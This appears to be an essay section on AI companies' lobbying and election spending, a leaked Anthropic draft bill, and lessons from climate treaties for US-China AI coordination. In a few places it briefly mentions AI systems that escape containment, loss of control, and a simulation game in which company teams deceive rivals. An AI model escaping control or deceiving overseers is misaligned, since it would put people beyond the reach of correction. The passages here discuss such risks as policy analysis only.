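The leading AI developers have only recently become large lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026. The older technology companies still spend more individually. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives the figures for Meta, and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports the Financial Times' figures for the first half of the year.

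| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | – |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | About $7.5 million | Up 61% on a year earlier |

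These sums are small for companies of this size. Three of them spent a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue alone in that quarter. The totals also cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including data centres and chip exports, so they don't measure opposition to safety rules. As POGO notes, some AI companies favour more oversight than others.

Much more money has gone into elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals, including Sam Altman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The center compares the donors to the oil industry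 and argues that such a small group can drown out the rest of the public.

However, the donors were split over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and generally opposes strict regulation. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic. Using campaign filings, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). About $21.3 million of that was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost in June, but he said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

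The AI committees then became more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash at its last report before the vote. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI committees backed lost. Public First, which had campaigned for that outcome, called the results "a crushing blow" to efforts against regulation.

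The combined election results of the AI and cryptocurrency industries are easy to misread, because most of the money spent on the losing side probably came from cryptocurrency companies. The two industries spent $250 million between them, and by the morning after the election they had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million. Its three largest general election losses cost $58.6 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*).

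Such spending can work even when it doesn't win elections, because much of a super PAC's influence comes from legislators' fear that it will spend against them next time. White thinks the cryptocurrency industry's losses have weakened that fear, and AI committees may have the same problem. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Someone who lives near a planned data centre may have a lot at stake, whereas Olson's theory assumes that each member of the public has too little at stake to act.

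### Has the money changed the law?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how AI companies might capture policy, based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems legislators think about at all, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about companies' influence on academic research, and nine about their control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These were opinions about what might happen, from a small group the researchers chose, and most of the election spending came later.

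The record of actual bills is mixed.

| Measure | What developers and investors wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, on safety plans and liability (2024) | OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation (2025) | Much of the industry supported it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53, on publishing safety plans (2025) | Anthropic supported it | Became law |
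| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Leading the Future opposed it and Anthropic supported it | Became law after the governor narrowed it, cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic supported it | Became law |

The RAISE Act is the clearest example of a weakened bill. But a governor may narrow a bill because of lobbying or because its critics had a point, and the outcome looks the same either way. Meng and Rode separated these two causes for the climate bill, but no study has yet done so for AI bills. Still, the industry couldn't stop every rule it disliked. The laws that passed mainly require companies to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have made it easier to sue them.

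### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had presented itself as the company most willing to accept regulation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block models that failed safety tests. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe several ways the draft differs from that position.

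| | Amodei's proposal in June | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| How the government blocks a model | It can block or deter deployment, taking the outside assessment into account | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court, which need not defer to the department or the evaluator |
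| When it can do so | When a model presents "unacceptable risks" in four areas | When harm is foreseeable and imminent, and would exceed $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |

Under the draft bill, a developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

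Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and finds problems in half the models it tests, while another charges $1 million and finds problems in a tenth. A developer in a hurry has reason to choose the second because it charges less and is less likely to find problems, even if neither fee depends on the result.

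The court would also have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law, since state courts and legislatures could no longer block one over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. But he thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

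Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He defended the court's role as protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government could never use the power. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law.

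That last point is accurate but not a full answer. California's SB 53 uses those thresholds to define the risks that companies must plan for and report, whereas the draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model. A threshold that works for planning and reporting may be much too high for emergency action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also objected to Cimino's comparison with workplace safety law. He noted that this law lets a court order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer.

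On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the wording on state laws was too broad. He said the company's position hadn't changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The draft looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light than to burden smaller rivals, because a startup could hire the cheapest evaluator as easily as Anthropic could. Anthropic also had a reason besides profit to want a court involved, since Hashim describes it as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But that reason doesn't explain why the draft would have evaluators certify themselves. A company with a good reputation for safety had backed weaker rules than it had recommended four months earlier, which is what capture theory would predict.

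The theory is worse at explaining what happened next. Within days of publication, a handful of lawyers, writers and advocacy groups had read the bill, explained its effects and got the company to promise changes. They could do this only because somebody had leaked the text. Advocacy groups partly solve the public's free-rider problem, because a few donors pay for expertise that benefits everyone.

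### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics of the proposals to slow AI development make the opposite complaint, that they would regulate too much and favour the wrong companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Amodei's plan a set of proposals "that all benefit Anthropic". He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but he thinks that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and that it wants the government to require the testing it already does.

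The critics are right that some safety rules would hurt particular rivals. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw any released model would effectively ban open-weight models, however small the developer's compliance costs. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more. Compute thresholds can exempt most startups, but they don't help a small company trying to reach the frontier.

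A slowdown protects the leader more if it limits the rate of progress than if it caps capability. Suppose the leader's capabilities stand at 100 and its rival's at 80, and both would otherwise advance by 20 a year. If the law limits everyone's progress to 5 a year, the rival is still 20 behind after two years. If the law instead bars anyone from going above 110 for two years, the rival catches up completely. The leader should therefore prefer a limit on the rate of progress. Amodei has proposed such a limit, which fits the critics' account, although it may also be easier to raise gradually as safety research advances.

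A company can also act from self-interest without seeking protection from competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a company that cares only about profit may slow down because it fears a disaster. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei also says it has given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account. In any case, the motives of a rule's supporters can't settle whether the rule is good, as Yandle's Baptists show. It is more useful to ask how much danger the rule removes and whether a careful newcomer could comply with it.

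### What each industry stands to lose

Strict climate policy makes a fossil fuel company's reserves less valuable. Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins (2015) estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would mean leaving a third of the world's oil reserves, half of its gas and more than 80% of its coal in the ground until at least 2050. If a company has 10 billion barrels of oil and expects to make $20 on each, leaving a third of them unsold costs it about $67 billion. The company has little reason to help write climate rules, because almost any effective rule would make it poorer.

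Unlike an oil company, an AI developer has no reserves that regulation could leave unsellable, and safety rules may raise the value of its assets. Suppose a licensing system costs the leading developer $100 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $1 billion a year of its sales, on which it earns a 20% profit margin. The leader gains $100 million a year overall. DuPont was in a similar position when it supported limits on CFCs once it hoped to sell the substitutes. But a rule that stopped a developer from selling its best model would hurt it much as a production limit hurts an oil company.

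| Rule | Likely effect on the leading developer | Likely effect on smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests and report incidents | Small cost | Larger cost relative to revenue |
| Licence before release | Delay, but fewer new rivals | May keep them out of the market |
| Pay for any damage caused | Large cost, since it has the most money to lose | Limited by what they can pay before going bankrupt |
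| Limit on capability | Loses its lead | Gain time to catch up |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Keeps its lead but grows more slowly | Cannot catch up |

If companies followed only their commercial interests, the leaders would support the first two rules and resist liability and limits on capability. The evidence partly fits this prediction. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in three states, while several large developers fought the bill that would have increased their liability. But Meta, which is well behind the leaders in revenue from AI models, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI supported one while its investors were funding a campaign against regulation. Both choices are hard to predict from market position alone.

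### Are a few large firms easier to police?

Concentration also helps regulators. An agency can put inspectors in five companies much more easily than in 5,000, and a large company has too much money and too many fixed assets to disappear when somebody sues it. In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states could not have collected that much from thousands of small sellers. The settlement also shows the risk of capture, because the states then passed laws that made smaller manufacturers set money aside for future claims, partly so that they couldn't undercut the companies that had settled.

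Banking offers the closest model for the evaluators Amodei has proposed. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser tested whether close supervision of banks works. Each regional office of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, concentrates on the largest banks in its district, so a bank can receive much more attention than one of the same size in another district. The closely supervised banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they grew no more slowly. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, so they were assessing their own employer, but comparing districts is a sensible method.

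The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the limits of such access. Until 2018, banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest rules. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion, a change Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had lobbied for. The bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them.

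Karpf thinks inspection would be weaker still at AI companies if the government didn't require it. He compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would have a strong reason to apply for a job there and to avoid annoying the company.

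A law could reduce both problems by charging developers a compulsory fee and letting a public agency hire the evaluators. The agency that supervises America's national banks already gets most of its funding from fees on those banks. If each of the five leading developers paid $40 million a year, the agency could employ 400 people at an average cost of $500,000 each. The companies could easily bear that expense, but they would still have a strong incentive to lobby over what the agency's staff were allowed to do.

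## Do companies or governments have to make the agreement?

A US agency with inspectors at all five leading American developers would still have no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba. Climate policy has the same problem because no government can regulate another country's power stations. Governments dealt with this by making the promises themselves and leaving each country to control the emitters on its own territory. In AI, companies have made most of the promises so far, and governments have barely begun to negotiate.

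### How the Paris Agreement divides the work

Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, countries aim to keep global warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member sets its own emissions target. It is legally required to submit a new target every five years and report its emissions, but not to reach the target. A committee reviews compliance but can't punish anyone.

The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries. Canada, which was going to miss its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The Paris negotiators gave up binding targets and got nearly every country to join. This fits Barrett's models, in which an agreement can have many members if it requires little more of them than they would do anyway.

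A national target cuts emissions only when a government turns it into rules for the people and companies that burn the fuel. The European Union requires roughly 10,000 power stations and factories to buy or hold permits for their emissions, and it has separate rules for cars and buildings. A later government can undo such rules. In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

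The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside the treaty. President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement rests. The other members stayed, but many were late with their pledges for 2035. About 120 countries had submitted one by the end of the UN climate conference in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. China promised to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak.

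In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if every country kept its pledge, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. Closing that gap of 0.3–0.5°C would require governments to pass and enforce the laws they have promised. But warming would still exceed the 1.5°C goal by 0.8–1.0°C, so the weakness of the pledges is a bigger problem than governments' failure to keep them. Forecasts were for 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, but some of the fall since then is due to cheaper clean energy rather than the treaty.

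### Must a government regulate private polluters?

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an opinion on what governments owe one another over climate change. Pacific law students had started the campaign for the opinion, and the island state of Vanuatu led the request at the UN General Assembly.

The judges unanimously held that governments have a duty to act under both climate treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Customary law requires a government to take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming the environment elsewhere. A government can breach this duty by failing to limit private companies' emissions, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuel production. Leaving the Paris Agreement therefore doesn't free the United States from every obligation. The opinion isn't binding,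 but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

Suing the producers directly has been harder. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, asked a German court to make the energy company RWE pay roughly €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of the flood defences his town needed, because RWE had caused about that share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 the court rejected his claim because the risk to his house was too small, but held that a large emitter could in principle have to pay its share. In November 2024 a Dutch appeal court cancelled an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but agreed that the company had a duty to reduce them.

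Dozens of American states, cities and counties have also sued oil companies. Early in 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law blocks such a suit by Boulder, Colorado. At that point no court had ordered a fossil fuel producer to pay damages for climate change. Even if many of these suits succeeded, they would mostly affect investor-owned companies, because state-owned companies, which produce much more of the world's fuel, are difficult to sue abroad. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation, though they may make it more expensive for companies to ignore the climate.

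### What AI companies and governments each control

An AI agreement would need things that companies have and things that only governments have.

| | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Models and staff | Hold the trained models and employ most of the people who understand them | Have small testing institutes |
| Knowledge of accidents | Usually learn of them first | Depend on companies to report them |
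| Chips | Own or rent them | Can block exports and license data centres |
| Rules | Can bind only themselves | Can bind every company on their territory |
| Money | Choose what to build and sell | Are large customers |
| Force | None | Police, courts and armed forces |

A developer can slow down without anyone's permission, but it can't make a foreign rival do the same, and antitrust law discourages it from agreeing on a common pace with domestic rivals. Companies can sometimes make promises across borders. The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments alongside American companies, but neither the Chinese nor the American government had to enforce them.

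Governments, by contrast, can write rules that bind every developer in the country, but they know much less than the developers about what those rules should cover. In Just Security, Chesterman traces how this happened. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of important ones. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Around 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

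A government can order companies to tell it what they know, but the order may not last. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

Procurement gives governments influence too, though they don't always use it to make AI safer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on stricter limits than the department wanted, refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

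### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have authority over all of the roughly nine leading developers. The two governments had taken a few steps together before 2026. Their officials met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese state television report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue held within those negotiations. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News'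 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet "by" November, while the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue that would meet "in" November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

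Chinese officials apparently meant to settle this in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone involved in the negotiations who said time had been too short in September. The commentary suggests that the two sides should first define what counts as a major risk, then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that doesn't report them. Bessent had some similar aims, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

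Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. If both sides understand the new agreement the same way, it goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But the main evidence for it is Bessent's television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

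There is no public sign that the November round settled what counts as an incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)). The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

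The governments also describe the problem differently. Xi talks about safety risks and human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and that he opposes global rules. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American developers to stay ahead. The US government tightened its chip controls again in the week of the summit. It is easier for China to call for restraint because it is behind and gives up less by doing so.

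Even a well-defined incident channel would depend on companies. Suppose a developer notices 80% of its serious incidents and tells its government about half of those, and the government passes on 80% of what it hears. The other country would learn of only 32%. If the government passed on everything, the figure would rise to 40%. If a law instead made the developer report every incident it noticed, the figure would be 64%, even if the government still passed on only 80%. So a domestic reporting law could do more for the channel than better diplomacy. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

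### Two countries before Paris

An agreement between the United States and China has led to a larger one before. The two countries set up a working group on climate change in April 2013, and in November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two countries produced more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so their announcement removed a common excuse for doing nothing. Most other countries announced targets over the following year, and the Paris Agreement also let each country choose its own.

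The September 2026 AI dialogue is more like the climate working group of 2013 than the climate deal of 2014. The American and Chinese governments took 19 months to get from the working group to the deal. On the same timetable, they would announce their first limits on AI in April 2028. If Chinese developers stayed seven months behind American ones, they would have matched today's best American models a year before that.

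The climate deal was also easier to make. Each government promised something it already had reasons to do, since China wanted cleaner air and American power companies were replacing coal with cheap gas. Outsiders could estimate emissions from fuel use. Neither government feared that the other would gain a permanent advantage by cheating for a year or two. An agreement to limit the rate of AI progress would share none of these features, though one on testing or incident reports would share some.

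The American half of the climate deal then met opposition at home. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the main rule for cutting emissions from power stations, and in 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. That agreement had almost 200 members and survived, but a two-country AI agreement would end if either government left.

The United States could offer China trade concessions in return for limits on AI. But the trade board the two countries set up in May appears to leave out AI and advanced chips, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. A deal that exchanged access to chips for inspections would need another forum.

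### What happens when people play out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers how companies and governments interact in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. It draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the standard version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a law, poaching staff or spying on a rival. Teams don't know what the others have chosen and can keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses. Most games had eight to 12 players, drawn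 from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. At least 39 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance.

Several patterns recurred:

- The company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.
- Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the players split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.
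- The company teams rarely cooperated until a government stepped in, by nationalising them or forming a partnership with them.
- Teams often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down, and spying was widespread.
- The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI.

Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators also came to think that any agreement would have to assure both democratic and non-democratic governments that they would keep their independence. This condition makes sense because a government that expects to lose its independence has little to lose by cheating, but most proposals for technical limits don't include such an assurance.

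These findings are weak evidence about what real companies and governments would do. They come from three facilitators who also helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and who kept written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also decided the results of the players' actions, so one who expected agreements to fail could have made failure more likely. The players had no shareholders or voters to answer to, and many came from groups already worried about AI. Because the game is built around a race, it can't show whether a race would have started anyway. It is more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed agreement, for example by testing what happens if a company tells its government one thing and does another.

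### Who should act first?

Amodei and others want companies to go first because they can act immediately, while a treaty could take years. But only two of about nine leading developers have promised to let in outside evaluators, and nobody can enforce those promises or the White House accord.

A single government could do more. An American law would bind all five leading American developers, including any that disliked it, and would remove the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement. Chinese developers are currently about seven months behind on average, so the usual objection that they would catch up is a reason against a long American pause, but not against testing or reporting rules that delay a model by a few weeks.

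Domestic laws can also reach foreign companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in Europe. Their maximum fine is generally 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A developer could still train a dangerous model elsewhere and keep it off the European market. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move ahead of Washington and build trust with China.

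Those who want to start with a US-China agreement, such as Goldstein and Salib, point out that only the two governments together can remove the fear of a foreign rival. Supporters of a broad treaty reply that a two-country agreement would leave out countries where the next developers might appear. In 2023 Chesterman renewed his proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. He conceded that nuclear material is much easier to define and track than AI. He also noted that international organisations are badly suited to including companies, even though companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

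In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that any binding agreement is possible yet and call coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Smaller powers hesitate to regulate the technology strictly because they worry about losing access to it.

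Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change this. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to new international safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter requirements for banks. They therefore want governments to get ready before a crisis by drafting treaties, giving their AI safety institutes emergency powers, and preparing ways to shut down dangerous models.

Events since Wilkinson and colleagues published their report in March 2026 partly support them. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small crisis, and within three months it helped produce company promises, an accord and the US-China channel, though none of these binds anyone to a limit. But examples like Chernobyl can make crises seem more likely to lead to reform than they are, because people remember the ones that did. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.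 Waiting for a crisis is also a much worse plan for loss of control of AI than for a banking collapse, since governments might not be able to recover from the first disaster.

The point about Chinese secrecy applies to some agreements more than others. Inspectors would need deep access to check how a model was trained, but they could count the chips in a data centre without seeing any weights. The two governments could exchange incident reports without admitting inspectors, which may be why they started with those.

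### Countries that bear the risk without building the systems

An escaped AI system or an engineered virus could harm people in Kenya or Peru, which have no frontier developers to regulate. Chesterman describes a tragedy in which those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and those with the most interest have the least power. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI that are open to all its members, but neither can compel a company or a government to do anything.

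These countries don't all want stricter rules. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many developing countries care more about getting chips, data and models, which only the United States or China can supply. A country that depends on a supplier for its AI will be reluctant to demand that the supplier slow down. Poor countries faced a similar conflict over fossil fuels, because they suffered most from warming but also wanted cheap energy.

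Small island states gained more influence over climate policy than their size would suggest. They helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, and in 2022 a UN conference agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change. They had votes at the UN and a shared position, and their moral claim was strong because they had caused almost none of the problem, but none of this gave them control over other countries' emissions.

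The legal argument that Vanuatu used might carry over to AI. The duty to prevent harm to other countries is much older than climate law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for smoke from a private smelter that had damaged farms across the American border. By the same reasoning, a government that let a developer run obviously unsafe experiments could owe compensation to the countries those experiments harmed, although no international court has ruled on this. The cause of the harm would often be easier to prove than in a climate case, because investigators might trace an attack to one company's model, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one company's carbon dioxide. But compensation would come after the damage, and there might be nobody left to pay it in the worst cases.
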